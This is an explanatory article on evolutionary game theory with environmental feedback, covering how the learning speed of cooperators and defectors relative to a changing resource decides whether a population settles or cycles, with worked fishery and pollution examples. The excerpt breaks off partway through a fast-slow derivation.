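# Learning speed and cycles of cooperation in evolutionary games with a changing environment

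## Cooperators, defectors and an environment that changes with them

Boats on a shared fishing ground can fish hard or hold back, and which choice pays better depends partly on how many fish are left. Extra hours at sea pay for themselves when the stock is large, but can cost more in fuel than they bring in when it is small. *From Ants to Fishing Vessels* (2020), a study of herding among harvesters, cites evidence that vessels choose where to fish partly from their own recent catches and partly from seeing where other vessels gather. That evidence is about location rather than effort, but if skippers also copy the effort of those who earn more, the share of boats that fish hard will change as earnings change. Meanwhile, the stock shrinks or recovers depending on how hard the boats fish and how fast the fish breed.

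The mix of careful and greedy boats in a fishery may settle down, or it may swing back and forth for as long as the fishery lasts. Evolutionary game theory, the study of how behaviours spread in a population when their success depends on what others do, has tools for working out which will happen. In many models, the mix settles if fishers learn slowly relative to how fast the stock changes, and cycles if they learn fast. However, learning speed alone does not determine the outcome.

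The models reduce the boats to two types. A cooperator always uses the strategy that spares or restores the shared environment, and a defector always uses the one that exploits it. Unlike tit-for-tat, neither strategy reacts to an opponent's past moves. The share of cooperators, x, ranges from 0 to 1. This is a crude picture of a fishing fleet, but researchers apply it to real ones. *Risk tolerance and control perception in a game-theoretic bioeconomic model*, for example, fits a model of cooperative and non-cooperative fishers to the shrimp fishery of Laguna, in southern Brazil.

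### Why defection wins in a fixed environment

Suppose first that the stock never changes. The standard model of the temptation to overfish is then the prisoner's dilemma, a game between two players who each cooperate or defect. Four payoffs define it, here with the usual textbook numbers:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator earns | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
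| Defector earns | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma because T > R > P > S. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, yet two defectors earn less than two cooperators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) adds a condition that matters only in repeated play, (T + S)/2 < R, so that two players cannot earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

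Now let a large population play this game in random pairs. A cooperator meets another cooperator a fraction x of the time and so earns 3x on average. A defector earns 5x + (1 − x), or 4x + 1. The payoff advantage of cooperating, written g, is the difference between the two:

g = 3x − (4x + 1) = −(1 + x)

This is negative for every x. For general payoffs, g = (R − T)x + (S − P)(1 − x), and the ordering of the payoffs makes both terms negative.

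The replicator equation turns payoffs into change over time. Taylor and Jonker introduced it in 1978, and its rule is that a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. With two strategies, the cooperators' payoff exceeds the average by (1 − x)g, so the rule becomes:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)g

The factor x(1 − x) is largest at an even split and zero when everyone behaves alike. With the numbers that Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016) use in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, the equation becomes dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x). The share of cooperators falls from any starting point between 0 and 1. Starting at 99%, it reaches 1% after about 6.6 units of time. The average payoff falls from about 3 to about 1 over that period, although each switch looked profitable to whoever made it.

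*Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), a review of the field, notes that cooperation can survive when pairing is not random, if cooperators mostly meet one another or if players interact only with neighbours.

Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, list the possible outcomes for two strategies with fixed payoffs: one strategy takes over, the two settle into a stable coexistence, or either can take over depending on the starting mix. Endless cycling is impossible because x alone determines which way x moves, so once x has risen through 40%, it can never fall back through 40%. A cycle requires another changing quantity, such as the share of a third strategy, as in rock-scissors-paper, or the size of a fish stock.

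### Copying and breeding lead to the same equation

The replicator equation came from biology, where a payoff means offspring and the young inherit their parents' strategy. Strategies among fishers don't spread this way, at least not on the timescale of interest, but the equation can still be used for people because it also arises when they copy those who are more successful.

Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, gives an elementary proof in which two players, a learner and a model, are drawn at random from a large population. Each has just played one game against a random opponent. If the model earned more, the learner adopts the model's strategy with a probability equal to the payoff gap divided by the largest gap the game allows. Otherwise the learner keeps its strategy.

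In the game above, the largest payoff gap is 5. A cooperator who earned 0 therefore always switches after comparing themselves with a defector who earned 5, and a cooperator who earned 3 switches with probability 2/5. A defector who earned 1 may also copy a cooperator who earned 3. At an even split, cooperators who compare themselves with a defector switch 40% of the time, while defectors who compare themselves with a cooperator switch 10% of the time, so cooperation declines.

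A switch requires a learner and a model with different strategies, which gives the factor x(1 − x). Because the chance of switching is proportional to the payoff gap, the net rate of switching is proportional to the difference between the average payoffs, g. So dx/dt equals x(1 − x)g divided by the largest payoff gap. Fontanari shows that the replicator equation no longer follows if the chance of copying depends nonlinearly on the payoff gap, as in the widely used S-shaped "Fermi" rule.

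The same equation covers inheritance and imitation, but the two versions scale the rate of change differently. The copying version divides it by the largest payoff gap, while the Stanford Encyclopedia's biological version divides it by the population's average fitness. In a fixed environment, these divisions affect only how soon the population reaches its end state, not what that state is. When the environment also changes, the population's speed has to be considered too.

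### Letting the environment respond

Let n describe the state of the environment, from 0 (poor) to 1 (rich). The usual way to make payoffs depend on n is to write down one payoff table for the poor state and another for the rich state, and then take their weighted average:

payoffs at n = (1 − n) × (poor-state table) + n × (rich-state table)

Weitz and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma above as the rich-state table. For the poor state they swap its rows, so that cooperators now earn 5 or 1 where defectors earn 3 or 0, and cooperation pays whatever the other player does. It looks odd that anyone should earn 5 on a ruined fishing ground. The dynamics depend only on differences between the strategies, however, and subtracting the same amount from both entries in a column makes the poor state as miserable as one likes without changing the path of x. With these two tables the advantage of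 cooperating works out to:

g(x, n) = (1 + x)(1 − 2n)

Cooperators do better when n is below one half and defectors do better when it is above.

The environment needs a rule of its own. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, take a fish stock that grows logistically, meaning quickly at moderate size and ever more slowly as it nears the most the water can support, and subtract the catch. Suppose, for illustration, that the water can support 1,000 tonnes, that a small stock grows at a rate of 1 per year before fishing, and that careful fleets remove 20% of the stock a year and greedy fleets 80%. A wholly careful fleet then leaves a stock of 800 tonnes and a wholly greedy one 200 tonnes. Label those levels n = 1 and n = 0, and the stock follows a compact rule:

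dn/dt = (0.2 + 0.6n)(x − n)

The stock always moves toward n = x, the level that current behaviour supports. This tendency, the environment's self-correction, is weaker when fish are scarce, because few fish produce few young. The first bracket is 0.2 for a depleted stock and 0.8 for a rich one.

Other environments have other rules. A pollutant that decays by itself gives a plain multiple of (x − n), and Weitz and colleagues use a resource with no natural level to return to, which keeps improving for as long as cooperators are numerous enough. All of them fit one pair of equations:

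dx/dt = x(1 − x) g(x, n)

dn/dt = ε f(x, n)

Here f gives the direction in which current behaviour pushes the environment, and the speed ratio ε is the speed of environmental change divided by the speed of strategy change. When ε is small, the fish respond slowly compared with the fishers, so learning is relatively fast.

### What "fast" refers to

Papers put ε in different places, so anyone comparing them has to check which quantity "fast" describes. Weitz and colleagues put it in the strategy equation, as ε dx/dt. In the *Supplementary Information for “Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks”*, Tilman and colleagues start from the same form, then rescale time, which moves ε to the environment equation, where their main text has it. This changes only the unit of time, so a small ε still means fast learning.

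Other choices do reverse the meaning. The most general version of the Tilman model has three separate speeds, and one of them, ε₃, multiplies strategy change, so a large value there means fast learning. *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024) places players on a grid with patchy resources and varies the resource's update rate. Oscillation gives way to equilibrium when that rate is high enough. This agrees with the claim that fast learning produces cycles, because the speed here is the resource's, and a fast resource means a large ε.

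Payoffs can also affect how fast strategies change. Under the plain replicator equation, doubling every payoff doubles this speed and so halves the effective ε. Under Fontanari's copying rule, doubling every payoff leaves the speed unchanged because the rule divides by the largest payoff gap. To judge whether a real population learns fast, one has to know how often people reconsider their strategies, how much is at stake when they do, and how long the environment takes to respond.

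### Testing whether a steady mix lasts

In a steady mix, cooperators and defectors coexist and nothing changes. Neither type earns more (g = 0), and the environment stays constant (f = 0). In the fishery example, this happens at x = n = 1/2, when half the boats are careful and there are 500 tonnes of fish. A real fishery might not stay at this point. To test whether the mix is stable, we introduce a small disturbance, such as a few extra greedy boats, and work out whether it dies away.

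For small pushes, curved equations behave almost like straight-line ones, and four numbers are enough to describe them. Together they form the Jacobian matrix, which records how a small excess in x or n changes the growth of each:

| | Effect of a small excess of cooperators | Effect of a slightly richer environment |
|---|---|---|
| On the growth of x | x(1 − x) ∂g/∂x | x(1 − x) ∂g/∂n |
| On the growth of n | ε ∂f/∂x | ε ∂f/∂n |

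The symbol ∂g/∂x means the change in g per unit change in x with n held fixed, and every entry is evaluated at the steady mix. The trace is the sum of the top-left and bottom-right entries. The determinant is the product of those two entries minus the product of the other two. The steady mix is stable when the trace is negative and the determinant is positive. If the determinant is negative, some disturbances grow without rotating, so the population moves away from the steady mix in one direction. If both the determinant and the trace are positive, disturbances also grow.

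In the fishery example, the top row of the matrix is 0 and −0.75, and the bottom row is 0.5ε and −0.5ε. The top-left entry is zero because at 500 tonnes an extra cooperator makes cooperating neither more nor less attractive to everybody else. The trace is therefore −0.5ε and the determinant 0.375ε, so the mix is stable and the fishers do not cycle for ever, however quickly they learn. The trace can be positive only if the top-left entry is positive. This condition is called self-reinforcement, and it means that, with the environment held fixed, cooperating becomes more attractive as more others cooperate. Because ε multiplies the stabilising bottom-right entry but not the top-left one, there can then be a critical speed ratio, ε_c, below which the steady mix is unstable.

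The same two numbers also show what the return to equilibrium looks like. Each disturbance is a combination of terms that grow or shrink at rates known as the eigenvalues of the matrix:

λ = ½ (trace ± √(trace² − 4 × determinant))

When the quantity under the root is negative, the eigenvalues are complex and the population spirals around the steady mix. The real part, half the trace, sets how quickly the spiral tightens or widens, and the imaginary part sets how quickly it turns. The example fishery spirals whenever ε is below 6. At ε = 1 each swing is about 6% the size of the one before, so the oscillation is hardly noticeable. At ε = 0.1 each swing keeps about 44% of its size, and at ε = 0.01 about 77%. Faster learning makes the oscillations in this fishery last longer, but they always die out.

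In a model with self-reinforcement, faster learning can turn the trace from negative to positive while the determinant stays positive, so that the inward spiral becomes an outward one. This is a Hopf bifurcation. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hopf bifurcation* defines it by a pair of eigenvalues whose real part is zero at the crossing, where a single cycle generically branches off as the equilibrium changes stability. In the standard case the cycle is stable and starts small. The University of Manchester's *Hopf bifurcations* works through an example in which the cycle's radius equals the square root of the distance past the threshold, so going four times as far past it doubles the radius. The Jacobian describes only small perturbations, however. As Tilman and colleagues point out, a local test cannot settle what happens to a population that starts far from equilibrium, and ruling cycles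 in or out there takes separate arguments.

### Three kinds of oscillation

Models in this field produce three kinds of sustained oscillation. A limit cycle is a closed loop of states that nearby paths approach, so the oscillations settle into a fixed size and period. A heteroclinic cycle is a loop through extreme states, such as a rich environment full of cooperators and then a rich one full of defectors. The population lingers longer near each extreme on every round, so each round takes longer than the last. A quasi-cycle is an irregular oscillation around a stable equilibrium, kept going by random noise. *Resonant Amplification of Demographic Noise in Stochastic Common-Pool Resource Dynamics* (2026) models quasi-cycles in which the noise comes from individual harvesters and units of resource changing one at a time.

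## The critical speed: when faster learning turns a steady mix into a cycle

The fishery in the previous section never cycled, however fast its skippers learned, because at the steady mix an extra cooperator did not change how attractive cooperating was to everyone else. Changing one payoff in that game gives it a critical learning speed, below which the population still settles and above which it swings between cooperation and defection indefinitely. Tilman and colleagues derived the condition that separates these outcomes for two-strategy games whose payoffs are a weighted average of a poor-state table and a rich-state table. The condition depends on the speed ratio ε and four incentives to switch strategy.

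### Four incentives to switch

The two payoff tables contain eight payoffs, but which strategy spreads depends only on four differences between the strategies' payoffs. Each difference applies in one extreme case, where the environment is either rich or poor and everyone else either cooperates or defects. Tilman and colleagues name the differences after a gold rush, in which people drop their restraint to exploit a rich environment, and an environmental movement, in which people adopt restraint to repair a poor one.

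| | Everyone else cooperates | Everyone else defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rich environment (n = 1): gain from defecting | Δ_L, the incentive to lead a gold rush | Δ_H, the incentive to follow a gold rush |
| Poor environment (n = 0): gain from cooperating | δ_L, the incentive to follow an environmental movement | δ_H, the incentive to lead an environmental movement |

The subscript shows what everyone else is doing, with L for low impact, the cooperators' strategy, and H for high impact, the defectors' strategy. Δ_L is how much more the first boat to fish hard on a full fishing ground earns than its careful rivals, and δ_L is how much a boat gains by holding back on a depleted ground where all the others hold back. With the rich-state payoffs, Δ_L = T − R and Δ_H = P − S. With the poor-state payoffs, δ_L = R − T and δ_H = S − P. Any of the four can be negative, which means that switching lowers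 the payoff.

Between the extremes, the payoff advantage of cooperating is a weighted average of the four:

g(x, n) = (1 − n)[δ_L x + δ_H(1 − x)] − n[Δ_L x + Δ_H(1 − x)]

In the fishery from the previous section, Δ_L and δ_L are both 2, and Δ_H and δ_H are both 1. The example that Tilman and colleagues simulate changes only δ_L, to 3. On a poor ground where others cooperate, the payoff from cooperating is therefore 3 higher than the payoff from defecting, instead of 2 higher.

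### Environments with a level to return to

The environment in this theory is either a renewable resource or a decaying one. The renewable kind is the fish stock of the previous section in general form. A stock m grows logistically at rate r toward a carrying capacity k. Cooperators harvest with effort e_L and defectors with a larger effort e_H, and a constant q converts effort into catch:

dm/dt = rm(1 − m/k) − qm[e_L x + e_H(1 − x)]

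With n scaled as before, the equation becomes:

dn/dt = ε[r − q(e_L n + e_H(1 − n))](x − n)

The square bracket equals r times m/k, the growth rate multiplied by how full the stock is. The model assumes that q·e_H is smaller than r, so some fish survive even if everyone defects, and the bracket never reaches zero.

A pollutant is the standard example of a decaying resource. Let m now be the amount of pollution, α the rate at which it breaks down, and e_L and e_H the emissions of the two types:

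dm/dt = −αm + e_L x + e_H(1 − x)

If cooperators emit 2 tonnes a year, defectors emit 10 and α is 0.5 per year, a population of cooperators holds the pollution at 4 tonnes and a population of defectors holds it at 20. Label the clean level n = 1 and the dirty level n = 0, and the equation shrinks to:

dn/dt = εα(x − n)

If the share of cooperators stayed constant, the environment would close 63% of the gap between n and x in a time of 1/(εα). *The evolution of forecasting for decision making in dynamic environments* (2021) uses this version because it has fewer parameters, and derives it as the large-population limit of a step-by-step process. The calculations below also use this version.

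### From three premises to a critical speed

The claim that fast learning produces cycles is the conclusion of an argument with three premises:

1. Neither pure population is stable. In a rich environment full of cooperators a lone defector does better than the rest (Δ_L > 0), and in a poor environment full of defectors a lone cooperator does (δ_H > 0).
2. Strategies are self-reinforcing at the steady mix. With the environment held fixed, cooperating pays better the more others cooperate (∂g/∂x > 0).
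3. The environment is self-correcting. It always moves toward the level that current behaviour supports.

Small disturbances to the steady mix therefore die out when the speed ratio is above a critical value, ε_c, and grow when it is below. Below ε_c, the population oscillates forever because it cannot settle at either extreme.

Because both pure populations are unstable, there is exactly one steady mix. The environment is constant only where n = x. On that line, g equals δ_H > 0 at x = 0 and −Δ_L < 0 at x = 1. Since g is at most quadratic in x along the line, it crosses zero exactly once between these endpoints, from positive to negative.

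Self-reinforcement takes a little more work. Differentiating g with n held fixed gives:

∂g/∂x = (δ_L − δ_H)(1 − n) + (Δ_H − Δ_L)n

Each bracket is an incentive to follow minus an incentive to lead. At the steady mix g is zero, which ties n to x, and substituting that relation leaves a much simpler expression:

∂g/∂x = (Δ_H δ_L − Δ_L δ_H) / D, where D = (Δ_L + δ_L)x + (Δ_H + δ_H)(1 − x)

D measures how much a richer environment reduces the advantage of cooperating. When D is positive, self-reinforcement requires Δ_H·δ_L > Δ_L·δ_H, that is, the product of the two incentives to follow must exceed the product of the two incentives to lead. Tilman and colleagues also require Δ_H + δ_L to be positive. This excludes games in which both incentives to follow are negative, since their product can still be large.

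The reward for following doesn't have to exceed the reward for leading in both environments. In the simulated example, the reward for following a gold rush is smaller than the reward for leading one (1 against 2), but the reward for following an environmental movement is three times the reward for leading one, and the products are 3 and 2. In the original fishery both products are 2, so the top-left entry of its Jacobian matrix was zero.

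What remains is to put the pieces into that matrix. Its top row is x(1 − x) ∂g/∂x and x(1 − x) ∂g/∂n, and for a decaying resource its bottom row is εα and −εα. The determinant is −εα·x(1 − x)(∂g/∂x + ∂g/∂n). The last bracket is the slope of g along the line n = x, and g crosses zero going downward, so the slope is negative and the determinant is positive at every speed. Stability therefore depends on the trace alone:

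trace = x(1 − x) ∂g/∂x − εα

The steady mix itself does not depend on ε, and neither does the first term. When self-reinforcement holds, the first term is a fixed positive number, and the sign of the trace depends on whether εα is larger or smaller than it. The two are equal at the critical speed ratio:

ε_c = x(1 − x) ∂g/∂x / α

For a renewable resource the reasoning is the same, with r − q(e_L n + e_H(1 − n)) in place of α.

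Without self-reinforcement, the trace is negative at every speed, so the steady mix is always locally stable. Without self-correction, the term containing ε disappears, and so does the threshold. For this reason, *Eco-evolutionary dynamics with environmental feedback* (2020), a survey of these models, contrasts the threshold result with the model of Weitz and colleagues, in which the resource has no natural level and the qualitative outcome is the same at every speed. If one of the pure populations is stable, the steady mix can still become unstable, but the population may then end up all cooperators or all defectors instead of cycling.

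### The threshold in a worked example

With the four incentives of the simulated example and α = 1, the payoff advantage of cooperating is:

g = 1 + 2x − 2n − 3xn

Setting n = x gives 1 − 3x² = 0, so the steady mix is x = n = 1/√3, or 0.577. At that point ∂g/∂x = 2 − 3n = 0.268, ∂g/∂n = −2 − 3x = −3.73, and x(1 − x) = 0.244. The trace is 0.0654 − ε and the determinant is 0.845ε. Because the determinant is positive, the steady mix loses stability where the trace reaches zero, so the critical speed ratio is about 0.065. The formula for ε_c that Tilman and colleagues derive in terms of the four incentives gives the same value.

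At the threshold the trace is zero and the eigenvalues are purely imaginary, ±i√(0.845 × 0.0654) = ±0.235i. Dividing 2π by 0.235 gives a period of about 27 units of strategy time, the time in which the replicator equation runs. The eigenvalues also show how the population moves near the steady mix at other speeds:

| Speed ratio ε | Path of a small disturbance |
|---|---|
| above 3.5 | returns to the steady mix without circling |
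| 0.065 to 3.5 | spirals inward |
| 0.0012 to 0.065 | spirals outward |
| below 0.0012 | moves away without circling at first |

The mix is stable, but the population returns to it in a spiral, across a more than fiftyfold range of learning speeds. Random noise can keep a population oscillating in that range, as a later section explains.

Tilman and colleagues simulate the game at two speeds. At ε = 0.65 the population settles well within the 40 time units plotted. This agrees with the eigenvalues, which imply that a disturbance circles the steady mix once every 9 units and shrinks to about 7% of its size each time. At ε = 0.063 the population ends up on a limit cycle, and the plot runs for 800 units. The long run is necessary because 0.063 is only 4% below the threshold, so a small disturbance grows by only about 3% per circuit and takes some 21 circuits, or nearly 600 time units, to double.

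A critical ratio of 0.065 means that learning has to be about 15 times faster than the environment before this population cycles. The ratio is the rate at which the environment closes its gap divided by the rate at which a strategy grows when it earns 1 more than the average, so the critical value depends on the size of the payoffs. If all four incentives doubled, ε_c would double to 0.13, and learning would need to be only about 8 times faster. If a pollutant closes 63% of its gap in ten years, one unit of strategy time at the threshold is about eight months, and the cycle takes about 17 years.

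The threshold also shifts with the incentives. The following table keeps Δ_L = 2, Δ_H = 1 and δ_H = 1 and varies only the incentive to follow an environmental movement:

| δ_L | Steady mix (x = n) | Self-reinforcement (∂g/∂x) | ε_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | none |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.101 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.124 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.115 |

Self-reinforcement grows steadily down the table, but ε_c rises and then falls. A very strong incentive to follow moves the steady mix toward full cooperation, where few defectors remain to switch strategies or be copied, so the factor x(1 − x) shrinks. Strengthening the incentive to follow therefore makes a population more prone to cycles only up to a point.

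With the same payoffs, the fishery of the previous section, whose stock recovers at a rate of 0.2 + 0.6n, has a recovery rate of 0.546 at n = 0.577. This is lower than α = 1 in the pollution version, so the critical ratio is higher, at 0.065/0.546, or about 0.12. When a stock recovers more slowly, cycles are possible at a lower learning speed.

### Why a delay leads to overshoot

The two derivatives in the example show why learning speed matters. If the share of cooperators rises one percentage point above the steady mix, the advantage of cooperating goes up by 0.0027 while the environment is still unchanged, which attracts more cooperators. Once the environment has fully caught up, the advantage is 0.035 lower than before the rise, which drives cooperators away. This second effect is about 13 times as strong as the first, but it develops only as the environment changes.

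If the environment responds quickly, the reinforcing effect has almost no time to act. A rise in cooperators improves the environment, which gives defection the higher payoff, and the share of cooperators drops back toward the steady mix.

When the environment changes slowly, the rise in cooperation reinforces itself for a while. By the time the environment has improved enough for defection to have the higher payoff, there are many more cooperators than in the steady mix. Their share then starts to fall, but it is still above n, so the environment keeps improving. This makes defection even more advantageous, and the share of cooperators drops below its level in the steady mix. The environment then deteriorates, again with a delay, until cooperation has the higher payoff and the share of cooperators climbs back above that level.

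At the threshold, the environment in the example peaks about 5.5 time units after the share of cooperators does, so the correction arrives roughly a fifth of a period late. The share of cooperators swings 3.7 times as widely as the environment, because the slow environment averages over the rises and falls in cooperation.

At the threshold, two rates are equal. An excess of cooperators reinforces itself at a rate of x(1 − x)∂g/∂x, or 0.065 per unit of time in the example, and the environment approaches its equilibrium at a rate of εα. The swings shrink if the environment's rate is larger. If the excess reinforces itself faster, they grow until the population nears the extremes, where x(1 − x) is small and strategies change slowly.

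### Where self-reinforcement comes from

The assumption that most needs justifying in a real case is self-reinforcement, meaning that a strategy earns a higher payoff when it is common. A shared resource does not create this effect by itself. The simplest model of harvesting a common resource lacks it and never cycles, as a later section explains.

Social norms can do this. Sigdel and colleagues built a model of forest cover in which people either favour conservation or do not, and Tilman and colleagues show how it fits their framework. The payoff advantage of favouring conservation is c − F + ξ(2x − 1), where F is forest cover, c is the value of conserving forest and ξ is the strength of the norm. The last term rewards the majority opinion, so it adds ξ to both incentives to follow and subtracts ξ from both incentives to lead.

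Suppose c = 0.75 and the harvest rate would halve the forest if nobody favoured conservation. Both incentives to lead are then 0.25 − ξ and both incentives to follow are 0.25 + ξ. The trace condition implies that the population cycles if people learn more than 1.5/ξ times as fast as the forest regenerates. This threshold is 15 for a norm of ξ = 0.1 and 7.5 for ξ = 0.2. Up to 0.25, a stronger norm makes cycles easier to produce because it strengthens self-reinforcement, but it also weakens the incentive to lead. Once ξ exceeds 0.25, nobody gains by leading a change in either direction. Both pure populations are then stable, and the population ends up in one of them whatever the learning speed.

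A psychological model by Rand and colleagues has the same structure with quite different contents. Some people deliberate before they act and others act on habit. Deliberators build institutions that make the environment more predictable, and in a predictable environment habit works well and costs less effort. Deliberating carries a fixed cost c and an extra cost, up to w, that is higher when deliberators are rare. This extra cost makes habit pay better the more common it is. Tilman and colleagues show that in this model Δ_H·δ_L − Δ_L·δ_H is exactly w, so without the extra cost there are no cycles at any speed. With it, the steady mix is unstable if the environment's response time τ satisfies:

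τ > (1 − w)² / [cw(1 − c − w)]

For c = 0.2 and w = 0.4, for example, the environment has to take longer than 11.25 units of strategy time to respond.

Competition between plants may be another case. Legumes host bacteria that take nitrogen from the air, and some of it leaks into the soil, where grasses can use it without fixing it themselves. Legumes therefore do well in poor soil and gradually enrich it, while grasses do well in rich soil and deplete it. Tilman and colleagues expect self-reinforcement here because an established species usually spreads more easily than the first few individuals of a new one can gain a foothold, which makes following more rewarding than leading. They also expect slow feedback, since legumes benefit from limiting how fast their nitrogen escapes. They infer both from general ecology rather than measured payoffs, so cycles in grassland are plausible but haven't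 been shown in any particular meadow.

### What is proved and what rests on simulation

The trace and determinant prove that the steady mix is locally stable above ε_c and unstable below it. Behavior farther from the mix requires separate arguments, only some of which are proofs.

Below ε_c, when neither pure population is stable, the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem shows that the oscillations persist. It implies that a path in a plane must approach a closed loop if it stays within a bounded region and never comes close to an equilibrium in the long run. Mixed populations in this model cannot leave the unit square. They cannot settle at a pure population, where a lone deviator would gain, or at the steady mix, which repels them, so they must approach a closed loop. The theorem does not show that there is only one loop, or that the population returns to the same loop after any disturbance. Tilman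 and colleagues rely on simulations for the claim that the oscillations are stable limit cycles.

Above ε_c, the Bendixson–Dulac test can exclude cycles altogether. Imagine following a small patch of neighbouring states as they all move according to the equations. If every patch shrinks, no closed loop can exist, because the area inside a loop would have to map onto itself and so could not shrink. The test allows one to measure area with a weight that varies from place to place, and Tilman and colleagues choose the weight 1/[x(1 − x)]. Every patch then shrinks provided that:

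∂g/∂x − εα/[x(1 − x)] < 0 for all x and n

Since x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4, the second term is always at least 4εα. The first term is never more than the larger of δ_L − δ_H and Δ_H − Δ_L. Cycles are therefore impossible if:

ε > max(δ_L − δ_H, Δ_H − Δ_L) / 4α

The supplement prints both differences with their signs reversed, but its preceding steps lead to the signs used above. In the worked example, the larger difference is 3 − 1 = 2, so cycles are impossible for ε above 0.5. The simulated run at ε = 0.65 is in this range, where the population provably settles from any mixed starting point.

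Between 0.065 and 0.5, the steady mix is locally stable, but the proof that every mixed population settles is incomplete. The test does not exclude a cycle at some distance from the steady mix, and the only evidence against one is that simulations found none.

The results for games without self-reinforcement have a similar gap. If leading pays better than following in both environments (δ_H > δ_L and Δ_L > Δ_H), the test excludes cycles at every speed. If leading outweighs following only when the incentives from the two environments are multiplied together, the test excludes cycles when the environment changes fast. A graphical argument excludes them when it changes very slowly, because the population then quickly reaches the curve on which g = 0 and moves along it to the steady mix. At intermediate speeds, the only evidence from Tilman and colleagues is what they describe as extensive simulations.

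For renewable resources, the exclusion test also requires e_L > 2e_H − r/q, which means the defectors' effort must be moderate. The fishery in the previous section, where careful fleets remove 20% of the stock a year and greedy ones 80%, does not meet this condition.

The first Lyapunov coefficient determines whether the cycles near the threshold attract or repel. If it is negative, the Hopf bifurcation is of the standard kind, and a small attracting cycle appears as ε falls below ε_c. If it is positive, a repelling cycle surrounds the steady mix at speed ratios slightly above ε_c. Gong and Cao (2021), in *Different Environment Feedback in Fast-slow Eco-evolutionary Dynamics*, calculated the coefficient for payoffs with Δ_H = 0.4, δ_L = 0.2, δ_H = 0.1 and any value of Δ_L. Their environment is a resource, like a mineral nutrient, that flows in at a constant rate and is consumed by both strategies.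 The coefficient is negative for every Δ_L between −1/60 and 0.8, so the cycles just below the threshold attract. The upper limit agrees with the condition for self-reinforcement, since Δ_H·δ_L and Δ_L·δ_H are both 0.08 at Δ_L = 0.8.

The same calculation also gives a negative coefficient for the worked example. Near the threshold, the environment swings by about 1.24√(ε_c − ε) on either side of the steady mix. At ε = 0.063 that is about 0.06, while the share of cooperators swings by roughly 0.2 either way. A population that learns slightly faster than the critical speed can therefore show large swings in behaviour while the environment hardly changes.

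For a renewable resource, Gong and Cao found that the coefficient is positive with the same payoff family and Δ_L between −0.1 and about −0.089. At Δ_L = −0.091 the critical speed ratio is 0.144. At ε = 0.145, just above it, the steady mix is stable but two cycles surround it, a repelling one inside an attracting one. A population that starts close to the steady mix settles there, while one that starts somewhat further away cycles for ever at the same learning speed. In such games, a fishery that has been calm for years could therefore begin to cycle after one large shock, such as a sudden collapse in the stock, without anyone learning faster than before. Tilman and colleagues had described renewing and decaying resources as qualitatively equivalent, but this example shows that results for one kind of environment do not always carry over to the other. It does not contradict the argument from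 the three premises, because a negative Δ_L means that a population of cooperators in a rich environment is stable.

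## What the cycle looks like when learning is very fast

Just below the critical speed ratio, the environment in the worked example barely changes over a cycle. At much smaller ε, nearly everyone cooperates for a long time, then nearly everyone defects for a long time, with comparatively brief switches between the two. Mathematicians call this a relaxation oscillation, a limit cycle in which slow phases alternate with quick jumps.

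Fast-slow analysis explains the shape of the cycle. If learning is fast enough, the environment hardly moves while strategies change, so we can study the two motions separately. We first hold n fixed and find where x goes, then let n drift while x stays there. According to *A predator-2 prey fast-slow dynamical system for rapid predator evolution* (2016), joining these pieces gives a path that, under some general conditions, approximates a true one well when ε is small. The calculations below use the payoffs of the worked example, for which ε_c is about 0.065, and the pollutant version of the environment with α = 1.

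### Freezing the environment

When n is fixed, the payoff advantage of cooperating, 1 + 2x − 2n − 3xn, depends only on x. In a population of defectors, the advantage is 1 − 2n, so a lone cooperator earns more than the defectors when n is below 0.5. In a population of cooperators, it is 3 − 5n, so a lone defector earns more than the cooperators when n is above 0.6.

| Frozen environment | Everyone defects | Everyone cooperates |
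|---|---|---|
| n below 0.5 | unstable | stable |
| n between 0.5 and 0.6 | stable | stable |
| n above 0.6 | stable | unstable |

When n is between 0.5 and 0.6, the outcome depends on the starting mix. The dividing line is x = (2n − 1)/(2 − 3n), so at n = 0.55 cooperation takes over if more than about 29% cooperate, and defection takes over otherwise. The steady mix, at x = n = 0.577, lies on this line. Very fast learners cannot stay there because a few extra cooperators or defectors push the whole population to full cooperation or full defection before the environment responds.

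When the environment drifts, neither phase can last. While nearly everyone cooperates, n climbs toward 1 and passes 0.6, where cooperation stops being stable. While nearly everyone defects, n falls toward 0 and passes 0.5, where defection stops being stable. The population therefore keeps jumping between the two phases, but each jump comes considerably later than the point where n crosses the threshold.

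### Why the jumps come late

When n passes 0.6, defecting becomes the better strategy, but almost no defectors are left to copy. Their number shrank the whole time n was below 0.6, and it has to grow back before the population changes noticeably. Meanwhile, the environment keeps improving. This is delayed loss of stability, in which the population stays near a state for some time after that state has become unstable.

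The same effect appears in the epidemic model of *Geometric Singular Perturbation Theory Analysis of an Epidemic Model* (Schecter, 2020), where people either behave normally or take precautions, and switch when they meet someone whose behaviour has a higher payoff. In the simulation, precautions have the higher payoff once more than 10% of the population is infected, and behaviour can change 200 times faster than the epidemic. Even so, people take up precautions only when infections reach about 18%, and drop them only when infections fall to about 5%. A second wave then peaks at about 13%. The oscillation is temporary here, since the epidemic dies out after two more switches.

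De Maesschalck and Schecter (2015), in *The entry-exit function and geometric singular perturbation theory*, prove that, in the limit of small ε, the delay ends when the repulsion the path has accumulated since the state became unstable equals the attraction it accumulated before. The result also covers a state that changes stability several times before the path leaves, in which case the path leaves at the first point where the two balance.

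In the worked example this takes a few lines. While nearly everyone cooperates, the small share of defectors, 1 − x, changes at the rate 5n − 3, and the environment follows dn/dt = ε(1 − n). Dividing one by the other gives:

d ln(1 − x)/dn = (5n − 3) / [ε(1 − n)]

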